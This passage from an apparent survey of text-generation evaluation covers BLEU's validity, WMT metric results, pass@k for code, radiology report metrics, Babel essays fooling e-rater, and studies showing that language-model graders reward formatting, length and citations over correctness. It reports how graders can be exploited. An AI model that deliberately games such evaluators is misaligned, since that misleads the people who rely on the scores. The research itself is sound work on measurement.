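The quality of the references also mattered. In five language pairs, human raters placed the reference translation above every system. In three others, including English to Russian, they placed it around the middle. YiSi-1, chrF, BERTScore and BLEU scored about 0.15 to 0.16 lower at system level in those three pairs, while several language models working without references did better there. The two versions of TASER show that a good reference helps language models too, mostly at segment level.

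A metric can lead at segment level, as YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore did, and still be poor at finding serious failures. Some systems translated into the wrong language, dialect or script, such as writing Serbian in the Latin alphabet when the task required Cyrillic. Lavie and colleagues tested whether each metric could identify translations that a rater had scored below 10 out of 100. For Serbian, a second human rater had an F1 of 86%, GPT-4.1 had 74%, YiSi-1 had 47% and chrF had 17%. The WMT25 challenge sets exposed other weaknesses that don't show up in these averages.

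### Can a metric find the errors?

Another part of WMT25 required programs to mark the exact words that were wrong. The organisers give the example of an Italian sentence meaning "We don't speak Italian" and the translation "I don't speak Spanish!" Suppose that an annotator marks "I" and "Spanish", which have 8 letters in all, and a program marks "speak Spanish", which has 13 characters with the space. They share 7 characters:

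precision = 7/13 = 0.54

recall = 7/8 = 0.88

F1 = 2 × 7 / (13 + 8) = 0.67

A program received half credit for marking the right characters with the wrong severity.

The best submission, GemSpanEval, was a Gemma 3 model further trained on MQM annotations. It averaged 13.5 on a scale of 0 to 100, only slightly above the older metric XCOMET, at 12.6. Lavie and colleagues report that a second human annotator averaged about 47 over 14 of the 16 language pairs. The human scores they list for those 14 pairs average only about 40, but both figures are far above the programs' results.

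Much of the second annotator's lead over GemSpanEval came from languages in which entire passages were wrong, since two people can easily agree that a passage in the wrong dialect is all error. The second annotator scored 93 on translations into Maasai, where systems often invented text, but only about 12 on translations into Japanese and Chinese. Without Egyptian Arabic, Bhojpuri, Maasai and Serbian, the second annotator averaged 27 and GemSpanEval 10. People were still much better than the program at finding the errors another person had marked, but they often disagreed too.

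The winner also depended on the averaging method. The main score pooled the characters from all the passages in a language pair, so passages with long errors counted for more. An alternative score gave every passage in a pair equal weight. The best system on that score was AIP, which used OpenAI's reasoning models. It scored 30, compared with 14 for GemSpanEval and 72 for the second annotator.

### What changed at WMT26?

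The language models in the WMT25 comparison are now old. *Hy-MT3* (2026) cites the report on WMT26, held in October 2026, with the subtitle "Compact open models are competitive quality evaluators". In *CompactQE*, Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. At system level, these models agreed with human judgements better than traditional neural metrics did, and better than human annotators agreed with each other. An average of many ratings is easier to match than one annotator's opinions, so this doesn't mean the models judge translations better than people do.

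Comparisons between the two years also need care because WMT changed the test. WMT (2026) lists 21 language pairs and a new rating method, contrastive ESA, in which annotators judge several translations of a passage together. The references had previously been written from scratch by professionals, but now some were machine translations that people had corrected, and others were generated and selected automatically. A corrected machine translation is likely to keep much of the machine's wording, which could raise the overlap scores of systems that produce similar wording.

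A new task was to identify translations with no errors, so that a publisher could use them without further checking. Garland and Berger (2026), in *Pterodactyl*, had to set a cut-off for this task before anyone knew how strict the new ratings would be. In earlier data, they had counted a translation as error-free if it scored at least 85 and had no marked errors. They looked for a grader whose accuracy would change little if the best cut-off turned out somewhat higher or lower.

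## What did researchers change in response?

Fifteen years after Callison-Burch and colleagues criticised BLEU in 2006, most translation papers still used BLEU scores as their only evidence of quality. Researchers did develop alternatives, including challenge sets, expert error marking (MQM) and checks that compare a summary with its source. Some tried to repair overlap metrics by standardising the software or rewording the references. Others stopped comparing wording and tested whether a program ran correctly or a medical report named the right disease.

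### How good was the evidence for BLEU?

In *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU*, Reiter (2018) collected 284 correlations between BLEU and human judgement from 34 papers. Reiter compared BLEU to a surrogate endpoint in medicine. Researchers may judge an AIDS drug by its effect on the amount of virus in the blood instead of waiting to see whether patients live longer, but they first need evidence that this effect predicts survival.

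Reiter borrowed a standard from medical research and called a correlation of at least 0.85 high and one between 0.70 and 0.85 medium. Most system-level correlations for translation were medium or high, but correlations for individual texts and for other kinds of text generation were poor.

Even the system-level results for translation varied widely. The table shows BLEU's correlation with human rankings of news translations in five of WMT's yearly evaluations.

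| Year | German to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 0.41 | −0.43 |
| 2012 | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| 2013 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 2014 | 0.83 | 0.22 |
| 2016 | 0.88 | 0.78 |

WMT changed its correlation formula in 2014, but that can hardly explain the fall in BLEU's English-to-German correlation, since the German-to-English correlation barely changed. A researcher testing new systems therefore couldn't know in advance whether BLEU would work as well as in 2013 or as badly as in 2014. Reiter concluded that BLEU was good enough to weed out bad ideas during development, but that a published paper shouldn't rely mainly on it.

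### What did papers report?

For *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (2021), Marie, Fujita and Rubino read 769 papers from 2010 to 2020 that compared translation systems. BLEU appeared in 98.8% of them, and 74.3% relied on it alone, with no other metric or human evaluation. That share rose to 82.1% in 2019 and 2020.

Better metrics were available. Researchers had proposed at least 108 during the decade, but 89% of them never appeared in another translation paper at the conferences surveyed. The share of papers that tested statistically whether a difference in scores could be due to chance peaked at 65% in 2011 and dropped sharply after 2016.

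Marie and colleagues used WMT's 2020 Japanese-to-English results to show how relying on BLEU alone can go wrong. The NiuTrans system scored 1.1 BLEU points higher than one from Tohoku University and its partners, a statistically significant difference that most papers would have reported as an improvement. On chrF, a character-based metric, the Tohoku system scored slightly higher, though the difference was not significant. Human raters ranked the Tohoku system first.

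A large difference in BLEU scores can still be statistically insignificant. When the researchers replaced one sentence of the Tohoku output with a single token repeated 10,000 times, the output's score fell from 25.5 to 18.7, but the difference was not significant in a bootstrap test. The test draws many random samples of sentences from the test set, and about 37% of those samples leave out the altered sentence.

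Marie and colleagues suggest that researchers kept using BLEU because they wanted to compare their results with older papers and felt they knew what a BLEU point meant. Some reviewers also expected it, and one was "rather suspicious" of a paper that reported METEOR scores but not BLEU.

Fewer translation papers now use BLEU, but most still did in 2025. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) analysed 3,334 papers on text generation from four conferences, using language models to extract information and checking samples by hand. The share of translation papers using BLEU fell from 88.6% in 2020 to 61.8% in 2025, when 39.0% used COMET. The 2020 figure is lower than in the earlier survey, probably because Marie and colleagues counted only papers that compared the quality of at least two systems.

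Only 26% of the translation papers included human evaluation. Across all tasks, the share that did fell from 51% to 43%, while the share using model graders rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025. Papers that used a model grader were somewhat more likely than others to include human evaluation, so the graders weren't simply replacing people. But only 16% of the 2025 papers compared model grades with human ones. For longer texts, *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) found that the share of papers with human evaluation was falling as the number of studies grew.

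Yang and colleagues also found that, in a sample of 50 papers, authors stated what BLEU was supposed to measure in only 12% of cases. Their answers varied, and included coherence, relevance and how much content a text retained. When a paper doesn't explain what BLEU is meant to measure, readers can't tell what has improved when the score rises.

### Standard scoring software

BLEU scores from different papers often weren't comparable, because the score depends on how a program splits text into tokens. Suppose the reference is "a well-known author" and the candidate is "a well-liked author". If a hyphenated word counts as one token, two of the candidate's three tokens match. If the program splits words at hyphens and counts each hyphen as a token, four of five match. *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* (Post, 2018) found differences of up to 1.8 points between common configurations.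 Authors often left out the settings or made them hard to find.

Post's solution was a program called SacreBLEU, which applies the tokenisation used at WMT and doesn't let users process the reference themselves. It also prints a signature, a line of text that lists the settings and software version, so that scores with the same signature can be compared.

Marie and colleagues showed how much text preparation affects metric scores by processing the same translations and references in different ways.

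| Processing before scoring | Tohoku, Japanese to English | Volctrans, Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.5 | 36.6 |
| All letters in lower case | 26.9 | 38.2 |
| Split into tokens | 26.7 | 37.1 |
| Split more finely, punctuation standardised | 27.8 | 39.5 |

The scores in the last row are 2 to 3 points higher than those in the first, although the translations are the same. This difference is larger than the improvement many papers claimed. In 2019 and 2020, nearly 40% of papers compared their systems with scores copied from earlier work, and not all of these papers used SacreBLEU. Researchers also can't run a significance test on copied scores alone, because the test requires the other system's translations.

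SacreBLEU makes scores comparable between laboratories, but it doesn't make them more valid. A translation that wrongly drops a "not" still scores too high. Software setup also matters for neural metrics. *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (2024) reports that old software versions and differences in numerical precision can produce inaccurate scores.

### Reworded references

In their rewording experiment, Freitag and colleagues tried to improve the references themselves. Human translators tend to follow the word order and sentence structure of the source, which produces a recognisable style called translationese. Machine translations often do the same. An overlap metric then rewards a system for sharing the translator's habits and penalises one that writes more natural German.

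In a first trial, the linguists made only small changes to the German references, and the scores hardly moved. Freitag and colleagues then asked them to reword the references much more heavily, and suggested using synonyms and different sentence structures.

The reworded references changed which phrases BLEU rewarded. For Facebook's English-to-German system, the 4-gram that most often matched the ordinary references was ", sagte er ." (", he said."), with 28 matches. Against the reworded references, names and facts replaced stock phrases at the top of the list, including "Wheeling, West Virginia" and the German for "7.5 magnitude earthquake", with three matches each.

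With the reworded references, BLEU agreed more closely with human raters. For the 22 systems in WMT's 2019 evaluation, Kendall's correlation between BLEU and the human ranking rose from 0.72 to 0.79. Ignoring ties, this means that the number of pairs of systems in the wrong order fell from about 32 to 24, out of 231. For the 2018 evaluation, the correlation rose from 0.75 to 0.91. Among the seven systems that people rated best in 2019, Facebook's, the human favourite, moved from sixth to first in BLEU's ranking.

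Freitag and colleagues also compared three systems whose training was known to affect how natural their output sounded. Back-translation adds training examples by machine-translating German text into English. Automatic post-editing uses a second model to make the output sound more natural.

| System | Human rating | BLEU, ordinary references | BLEU, reworded references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on existing translations | 84.5 | 39.4 | 12.5 |
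| With automatic post-editing | 86.1 | 34.6 | 12.7 |
| With back-translation | 87.8 | 37.9 | 12.9 |

Scoring against ordinary references ranked the worst system first. Scoring against the reworded ones gave the right order, but with gaps of only 0.2 points, so this is weaker evidence than the results for all 22 systems. Freitag and colleagues wondered whether low BLEU scores had led researchers to abandon methods that worked.

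Adding references was less effective than rewording them. BLEU with two ordinary references had a correlation of 0.75, slightly below the 0.76 it had with the better one alone. If both translators write translationese, the second reference mostly adds more of the same style. Using all four references, two ordinary and two reworded, also gave 0.75, because the ordinary ones still supplied most of the matches.

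Reworded references cost more, since linguists have to write them, and they don't improve every metric. TER, which counts the edits needed to turn a candidate into the reference, was no better with them. They also don't make BLEU more sensitive to a single crucial word.

### Running the program instead of reading it

For computer code, researchers could test what a candidate does. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced Codex, an OpenAI model that writes Python programs. One test problem in the paper is to write a function that adds 1 to every number in a list called `l`. Suppose the reference solution is `return [i + 1 for i in l]`. The table shows the BLEU scores of two candidates, with every name, number and symbol counted as a token.

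| Candidate | Does it work? | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| `return [i - 1 for i in l]` | no | 0.66 |
| `return list(map(lambda x: x + 1, l))` | yes | 0 |

The first candidate shares nine of its ten tokens with the reference, but it subtracts 1 instead of adding it. The second gives the right answer in a different way but shares no run of three tokens with the reference, so its score is zero.

Chen and colleagues found the same problem in Codex's output. For each coding task, they compared the BLEU scores of correct and incorrect programs. The two ranges overlapped substantially, and incorrect programs often scored higher than correct ones. *VerilogEval* (2023) found a similar overlap in the two tasks it examined in Verilog, a language for designing computer chips.

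Chen and colleagues therefore judged programs by running them. Their benchmark, HumanEval, has 164 problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. A test gives the program an input, such as the list [1, 2, 3], and checks that the result is correct, in this case [2, 3, 4]. People wrote the problems from scratch because the training data included much of the code on GitHub, which already had solutions to many existing problems.

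The score, pass@k, estimates the chance that at least one of k programs passes all the tests. If a model writes n programs for a problem and c of them pass, then:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs out of n, so the fraction is the chance that all k chosen programs fail. If two out of ten programs pass and k is 3, the fraction is 56/120 and pass@3 is about 0.53. The final score is the average over all the problems. With k = 1, it is the share of programs that pass.

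The largest Codex model solved 28.8% of the problems with one program each, while GPT-3 solved none. A version with further training solved 37.7% with one program per problem and 77.5% with 100. But the 77.5% figure assumes that someone can use the tests to pick out a working program. When the researchers instead picked the program to which the model gave the highest average probability per token, it solved 44.5%.

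Code researchers largely adopted this approach. Yang and colleagues counted 401 papers on code generation and found that the most common measures were accuracy, used in 33%, and pass@k, used in 30%. BLEU was not among the top three.

### How can a wrong program pass?

A program can pass every test and still be wrong, if the tests don't cover the case in which it fails. Another HumanEval problem asks for the sum of the odd numbers in even positions, counting the first position as 0. Its description includes three examples:

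| Input | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| [5, 8, 7, 1] | 12 |
| [3, 3, 3, 3, 3] | 9 |
| [30, 13, 24, 321] | 0 |

A program that doesn't check whether the numbers are odd gets the first two answers right but wrongly returns 54 for the third. A program that adds up every number below 10 in an even position gets all three right, but for the list [2] it returns 2 instead of 0. A program could even get all three right by storing the answers and looking them up.

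More tests would catch these mistakes, but no finite set of tests can rule out every wrong program. As with reranking, the risk of accepting a wrong program grows with the number of attempts, since pass@100 counts a problem as solved if any of 100 programs passes. Training a system on test results creates the same incentive as training it on BLEU, although a program must do more than resemble a correct one to pass.

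Tests also miss some qualities, such as whether another programmer can understand the code. Most writing has no equivalent of a unit test. A translation succeeds if its readers can understand and use it, and finding that out takes time and people. Reiter suggested measuring how long editors need to correct a translation, or giving different users different systems and comparing the results. Of the 34 papers in Reiter's review, only one compared system-level BLEU scores with people's success at a task, and all the correlations it found were low or negative.

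### Medical reports that miss the disease

Radiology reports are especially easy to imitate. Much of a typical report says that something is normal, in phrases that recur from one patient to the next. Suppose the radiologist's report on a chest X-ray, which serves as the reference, is:

> The heart is normal in size. The mediastinum is unremarkable. There is a small left pleural effusion. No pneumothorax. The bones are intact.

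The important finding is the pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lung. A system that produces a standard normal report might write:

> The heart is normal in size. The mediastinum is unremarkable. There is no pleural effusion. No pneumothorax. The bones are intact.

This report misses the only abnormality, but 25 of its 26 tokens match the reference and its BLEU score is 0.83. The short report "Small left pleural effusion." includes the abnormality, but the brevity penalty reduces its score to 0.01.

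Pino, Parra and colleagues (2020) found in *Inspecting state of the art performance and NLP metrics* that simple and even naive methods came close to the best published systems on most of the usual text metrics. *DiffVP* (2026) warns that reports with opposite diagnoses can get similar scores.

Some researchers extracted the findings from each report and compared those. The program CheXbert labels a report for 14 common chest X-ray observations. It should mark the effusion as present in the reference and absent in the normal report, so the normal report gets no credit for finding it. But *GREEN* (2024) points out that 14 observations cover only a narrow part of what a report may contain. A label for "pleural effusion" also can't show whether the report put the fluid on the correct side.

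*Vision-language models for medical report generation and visual question answering* describes a more detailed metric, RadGraph F1. A language model turns each report into a graph, with clinical terms as nodes and the relations between them as edges. "Small left pleural effusion" might yield four terms and three relations, such as "effusion" located at "pleural". A term matches only if its wording and type are the same in both graphs. The types distinguish observations that are present from those that are absent. RadGraph F1 is the average of the F1 score for terms and the F1 score for relations.

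Suppose RadGraph finds 12 terms and 7 relations in the reference, and 10 terms and 5 relations in the normal report. Nine terms and four relations match:

F1 for terms = 2 × 9 / (12 + 10) = 0.82

F1 for relations = 2 × 4 / (7 + 5) = 0.67

RadGraph F1 = (0.82 + 0.67) / 2 ≈ 0.74

| Report | BLEU | RadGraph F1 | CheXbert label for effusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard normal report | 0.83 | 0.74 | wrong |
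| "Small left pleural effusion." | 0.01 | 0.55 | right |

RadGraph F1 greatly narrows the gap, but in this example it still gives a higher score to the report that misses the disease. It weights all terms equally, so four correct statements about healthy organs outweigh one missed abnormality. The short report can score even lower if it uses different terms from the reference. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), by the developer of a radiology model, describes a correct answer, "Cervical spondylosis", that scored zero on BLEU, ROUGE-L and RadGraph F1.

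*Faithful AI in Medicine* describes a study in which RadGraph F1 and BERTScore tracked radiologists' judgements more reliably than BLEU or a score based on the 14 observations, but *GREEN* calls RadGraph F1's correlation with radiologists low. According to *ReEvalMed* (2025), radiologists showed little consensus on how many errors a report contained or how serious they were, so close agreement with their counts isn't enough to validate a metric.

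Unlike BLEU, content metrics depend on another model to read the report, and *S-RRG-Bench* (2025) notes that this model's mistakes carry over into the score. Content metrics also still compare the candidate with a reference, not with the scan, so a system loses points for reporting a fracture that the radiologist overlooked.

Adoption was slow in radiology too. *A Survey of Deep Learning-based Radiology Report Generation Using Multimodal Data* (2024) counted 90 works that used BLEU, 40 that compared extracted observations, and 5 that used metrics based on RadGraph. More recent methods use language models to check a report finding by finding. *RadMatch* (2026) records a verdict and a level of clinical significance for each finding, including normal ones, so a reader can trace every error the metric counts.

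### Why keep overlap metrics?

Overlap metrics are still useful because they take almost no effort to run once the references exist. Testing code takes more work. Chen and colleagues had to build a sandbox, an isolated environment where a harmful program couldn't damage the computer or reach the network.

Anyone with the texts and the settings can also reproduce an overlap score exactly. This is harder with model graders. *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2025) notes that most are commercial models that their owners update frequently, so the same request may get a different score next year. BLEU also has a long record of past results and works in languages for which no trained metric exists. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) adds that BLEU is good at identifying poor translations and large improvements.

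The third advantage is that BLEU is independent of the systems it scores. It contains no language model, so it can't share a blind spot with a system just because both learned from similar data. Yang and colleagues recommend COMET or MetricX-25 as the main measure of translation quality, with BLEU only for comparison with older work. That advice is hard to reconcile with the WMT25 results, in which BLEU agreed with human raters better than either metric did. This was partly because developers had built some systems to score well on metrics like COMET. BLEU would lose its advantage if developers went back to optimising for it.

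An overlap metric can also serve a limited purpose alongside a better test. *CodeForge-MA* (2026), which describes a system for writing code, uses pass@1 as its main measure. Because a program either passes or fails, that score is not very informative early in training, when almost every program fails. The developers therefore also track CodeBLEU, which combines BLEU with comparisons of the programs' structure and of how data moves through them. They use it to check whether training is stable, but never to choose between models.

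## Do language models acting as graders reward form over content?

Programs graded student essays without a reference years before language models did. E-rater, a program from the US testing organisation ETS, gave one of the two scores on each essay in the Graduate Record Examinations, a test for admission to graduate school. Les Perelman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology suspected that such programs ignored meaning, and tested them with nonsense essays from a program called the Babel Generator.

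Essays generated by the Babel software are grammatical and packed with keywords but rarely make sense, according to Business Insider's *This Software Can Write A Grade-A College Paper*. One that Perelman submitted to MY Access!, a writing tutor that used the same scoring technology as the Graduate Management Admission Test, scored 5.4 out of 6. Perelman's *BABEL Generator* reports that the gibberish consistently got high scores on various scoring platforms, including e-rater and Vantage Technologies' Intellimetric.

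Essay-scoring programs relied on proxies, countable features that tend to go with good writing. A commentary from the National Education Policy Center says e-rater rewarded features such as essay length, the number and length of paragraphs, and long, uncommon words. In *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, Perelman argues that students could get a high score on any paper, however incoherent, by adding such features.

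Two years before Perelman's experiment, a demonstration had shown that the programs' scores on ordinary essays aligned reasonably well with human scores (Education Week, 2014). Students who write long, well-organised essays with a large vocabulary usually have something to say, so these features work as proxies for content unless someone produces them without meaning.

ETS responded by developing a detector for Babel essays. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018) studied whether e-rater could recognise these essays without flagging genuine ones. A patent from December 2023, *Developing An E-rater Advisory To Detect Babel-generated Essays*, describes a classifier trained on both nonsense and good-faith essays. Perelman objected that this solved a problem that didn't exist, because the Babel Generator was a research tool that students couldn't use in a test. The detector recognises essays like the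 nonsense in its training data, but it doesn't change what e-rater rewards in other essays.

### How a model grader works

A model grader receives a text and instructions for judging it. The simplest instruction is to score the text, for example from 1 to 10. According to *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024), context easily sways such scores when the grader has no reference answer, and asking the grader to choose between two answers reduces the problem.

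*TrustJudge* (2025) includes a typical prompt for such a pairwise choice. It instructs the model to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, explain its choice briefly, and finish with "[A]" or "[B]" for the better answer or "[C]" for a tie. The model must also ignore the answers' length and order. Graders often favour an answer because it comes first or second, so researchers commonly run each comparison twice with the answers swapped.

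A grader can also check an answer against a reference. In *MP-Bench* (2026), a test of how well voice assistants follow group conversations, GPT-5 uses a transcript, a question and the correct answer to judge whether the assistant's answer is right. Other graders use a rubric, a list of criteria to check one by one. A rubric for medical advice might include giving the right dose and saying when to see a doctor.

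Unlike BLEU, a model grader can read the source, work out its own answer, and write out its reasoning before grading. It could detect a missing "not" and penalize it heavily. But an instruction to consider accuracy doesn't determine how much an error will affect the grade. Model graders have given high grades to empty answers and to answers that were the same for every question.

### Wrong facts against bad grammar

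In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) tested how graders weigh different faults. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in twelve ways, then checked and edited the answers. Some answers were correct and well written. Others contained factual errors, spelling mistakes or bad grammar. Each kind came in versions of about 100 and 50 words.

For a question about dealing with stress, the answer with major factual errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a mixture of flute-playing and yoga. The ungrammatical answer gave sensible advice in sentences such as "You can too to connect with others so express your feelings".

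GPT-4, Claude 1.3 and 377 crowd workers compared the answers in pairs. Twenty experts, all with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, judged a sample of 200 of the 5,280 comparisons. Wu and Aji turned the choices into Elo ratings, a system for ranking chess players. If two kinds of answer have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected result for A, where a win counts as 1 and a tie as 0.5, is:

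E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

After each comparison, A's rating changes by 32 × (actual result − E_A), so an unexpected win raises it more than an expected one. E_A is 0.5 when the two ratings are equal and 0.91 when A leads by 400 points. The table shows the ratings for seven of the twelve kinds of answer.

| Answer | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
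| Correct, 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1137 | 1415 | 1265 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| Spelling mistakes | 1041 | 1138 | 1213 | 1126 |
| Bad grammar | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |

Both models rated answers with several major factual errors above correct answers with bad grammar. GPT-4 rated the false answers 90 points higher, which corresponds to an expected result of 0.63 for the false answer. The experts strongly favoured the correct but ungrammatical answer, with an expected result of 0.78. Both models also rated longer answers with several minor errors above short correct ones. GPT-4 sometimes preferred even an answer with major errors to a short correct one after pointing out the errors in its explanation.

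Some of this preference for form follows from the instructions, which listed "level of detail" as a criterion and so favoured longer answers. Bad grammar also affects a whole answer, while a minor error may be a single invented name. When answers had the same length and language, both models ranked them in the right order, from correct to badly wrong. GPT-4's ratings fell by 621 points from the correct answers to those with major errors, compared with 270 for the experts and 66 for the crowd workers. GPT-4 could evidently recognise factual errors, but it gave them too little weight when the alternative was short or ungrammatical.

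### Do the preferred models know more?

Graders' preferences can also determine which AI model appears better. In Arena-Hard-Auto, a popular benchmark of 500 questions, a grader writes its own answer to each question, then compares the tested model's answer with a fixed baseline model's answer. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) examined whether models that do well on this benchmark also do well on tests with known answers.

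For eight leading models, scores on LiveBench and HELM, two collections of tests with known answers, had a correlation of 0.94. Their correlations with Arena-Hard-Auto, in which a language model compares chat answers, were only 0.51 and 0.40. The grader isn't necessarily the cause of the low correlations, since tests of knowledge and comparisons of chat answers measure different things. But Feuer and colleagues also found a direct conflict between the test results and the grader's judgments.

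They combined 19 existing tests into a benchmark of knowledge, instruction following and safety, then tested versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on it. The table shows two versions trained on different sets of example answers (Tulu and Magpie), before and after further training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

| Training | Knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard-Auto |
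|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 25.5 | 43.8 | 50.6 | 4.3 |
| Tulu and preference pairs | 24.5 | 44.5 | 51.0 | 12.4 |
| Magpie | 23.6 | 36.6 | 43.9 | 18.0 |
| Magpie and preference pairs | 21.8 | 38.5 | 48.9 | 40.8 |

At each stage, the Tulu version did better on all three measured abilities, but the Magpie version scored more than three times as high on Arena-Hard-Auto. Preference training more than doubled both versions' Arena-Hard-Auto scores while their knowledge scores fell.

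Feuer and colleagues asked the graders to judge style, completeness, correctness, safety and conciseness separately, as well as overall quality. Averaged over four graders (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet), the overall score's correlation across the tested models was 0.999 with style, 0.88 with correctness and 0.11 with conciseness. These correlations don't prove that style caused the overall scores, because the same grader gave both and may have been generous about the style of an answer it already rated highly overall.

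A second experiment provides better evidence. The researchers made one change at a time to every answer from the best-scoring Llama version and had GPT-4o mini grade the results.

| Change to the answers | Drop in score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, with a narrow vocabulary | 8% |
| One important fact made false | 13% |
| Compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic and irritating tone | 96% |

A score of 40 would fall to about 35 if every answer contained an important falsehood, but to less than 2 if every answer were sarcastic. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because sarcasm affects every sentence and a false fact may affect only one. Still, most users would rather have a sarcastic answer than a polite one with the wrong dose of a medicine. Feuer and colleagues warn against extending their results to all benchmarks that use model graders, since they examined only this one.

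### Changing only the presentation

More recent studies have tested graders by rewriting an answer without changing its content. *Auditing the Judge* used cases where people and models disagreed to identify features that might be misleading the models. It then added those features to answers on which people and models had agreed, and checked whether the models' judgments changed.

According to EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites*, the version published in November 2026 used 1,830 cases of disagreement. Rewriting an answer as a comprehensive list reversed the choice in 28.6% of cases on average. The rate was 19.6% for a focus on implementation, 15.4% for a professional tone, 8.3% for technical jargon and 7.9% for a narrative structure. The average across the five features was about 16%.

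GPT-4o, the only grader that EconoTimes names, reversed its choice in 39.4% of cases when the answer became a list. In a separate test, changing the length of an answer reversed 36.6% of its choices. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, so the model was two and a half years old when these figures appeared. Some of the changes could also affect content, since an answer that focuses on implementation may give advice that the original didn't.

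Soumik's *Judging the Judges* compared five graders from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Style had by far the largest effect of the biases tested, mostly because the graders preferred answers with Markdown formatting, such as headings, bold text and lists, to plain prose. Bias scores ranged from 0.10 to 0.76 for style and never exceeded 0.04 for the order of the answers.

Length affected the five graders differently. Llama and two Gemini models preferred longer answers, Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred concise ones, and GPT-4o was almost neutral. GPT-4o could still have reversed 36.6% of its choices in the other study, because reversals in opposite directions cancel out in a bias score but all count toward a reversal rate. When one answer had been cut off partway, each of the five graders chose the complete one at least 88% of the time. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*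 (2026) found a length bias in three of the four graders it tested.

Citations can influence graders in a similar way to formatting. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) tested graders on pairs of answers with the same content, only one of which had what looked like a citation. On questions from HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, GPT-5.5 chose the answer with the citation 85.8% of the time. A Claude model did so 50.9% of the time and a DeepSeek model 47.2%, close to the 50% expected from a grader that ignored the citation. Extra length didn't explain the effect, because naming a source had more influence than adding evidence without one.

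Other graders have penalised fake citations and emotional language instead of rewarding them. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), when a fabricated citation changed a grader's verdict, the change went against the answer containing it in 89% of cases. When an emotional rewrite changed the verdict, the change went against the rewritten answer in 97% of cases. Penalising a fake citation may be right if the grader recognised it as fake. But an emotional tone has no bearing on whether an answer is correct, so penalising it is also a preference about form.

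Newer models don't seem to have outgrown these biases. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested for twelve and found that even strong graders such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet were highly susceptible to several of them. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) compared older and newer graders on twelve tests, including tests of answer order and emotional tone. With the changes expected by chance subtracted, GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 14.0 verdicts per 100, GPT-4o changed 8.7, and the median for five graders from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, was 9.7.

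### Hollow research ideas

If AI systems propose thousands of research ideas, someone has to decide which ones are worth testing in an experiment. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, examined whether language models could make that choice. They took 600 ideas from papers at two machine learning conferences and had DeepSeek-V3 write different versions of each.

Some versions changed only the presentation, for example by making the idea sound more visionary, confident or novel. Others changed the substance. A "hollow" version kept the persuasive language but removed the support for the idea, a "flawed" version contained a logical weakness, and an "enriched" version added useful information. The graders scored every version for novelty, feasibility, significance, rigour and clarity.

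Ji and colleagues calculated three results for each grader. The first is the effect of style:

style effect = average of |score of restyled version − score of neutral paraphrase|

The published formula also includes the score of a plain version, but that score cancels out. The second result is the share of pairs in which the version with better content scored higher when neither had extra hype. The third is the same share for harder pairs, in which a good idea in plain language was paired with a weak one in persuasive language. The table shows the results when the graders saw only the ideas, without related research.

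| Grader | Style effect | Better content scored higher | Good plain idea beat weak persuasive one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.78 | 86% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.49 | 76% | 75% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.31 | 51% | 63% |
| AI-Scientist-Llama3.1-8B | 0.48 | 45% | 72% |
| OpenReviewer | 0.49 | 16% | 61% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.35 | 2% | 1% |

Qwen3.5-4B followed the content in most cases despite being the smallest model in the table, while Llama-3.1-8B almost never did. A tie counted as a failure, so a grader that gave every idea the same score would get 0% in both of the last two columns. OpenReviewer, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to review papers, came close to giving every idea the same score when it also received a fixed set of papers from the idea's field. Its style effect was only 0.08, but it scored 0% on both tests of content. Style changed the scores of Llama-3.1-8B itself more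 than those of any other grader, so it can't have been giving every version the same score.

Giving graders related research didn't reliably help. When DeepSeek-V3.2 received the titles and abstracts of the 50 papers most relevant to each idea, the share of good, plainly written ideas that outscored weak, persuasively written ones fell from 75% to 42%. Style also affected its scores less, so the added material may just have made the scores more alike.

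The style effect probably overstates the graders' mistakes. Clarity was the most affected of the five scores, and a wordy version of an idea can be less clear. Two human annotators also checked samples of the rewritten ideas and judged the scientific quality unchanged in only 82.5% of the most heavily promoted ones, so some differences in score may have been justified. Half of the six graders build on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest current models.

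Even small effects can matter when only a few ideas receive funding. Changing the style replaced 4.6% of the five highest-ranked ideas and 15.9% of the top 30.

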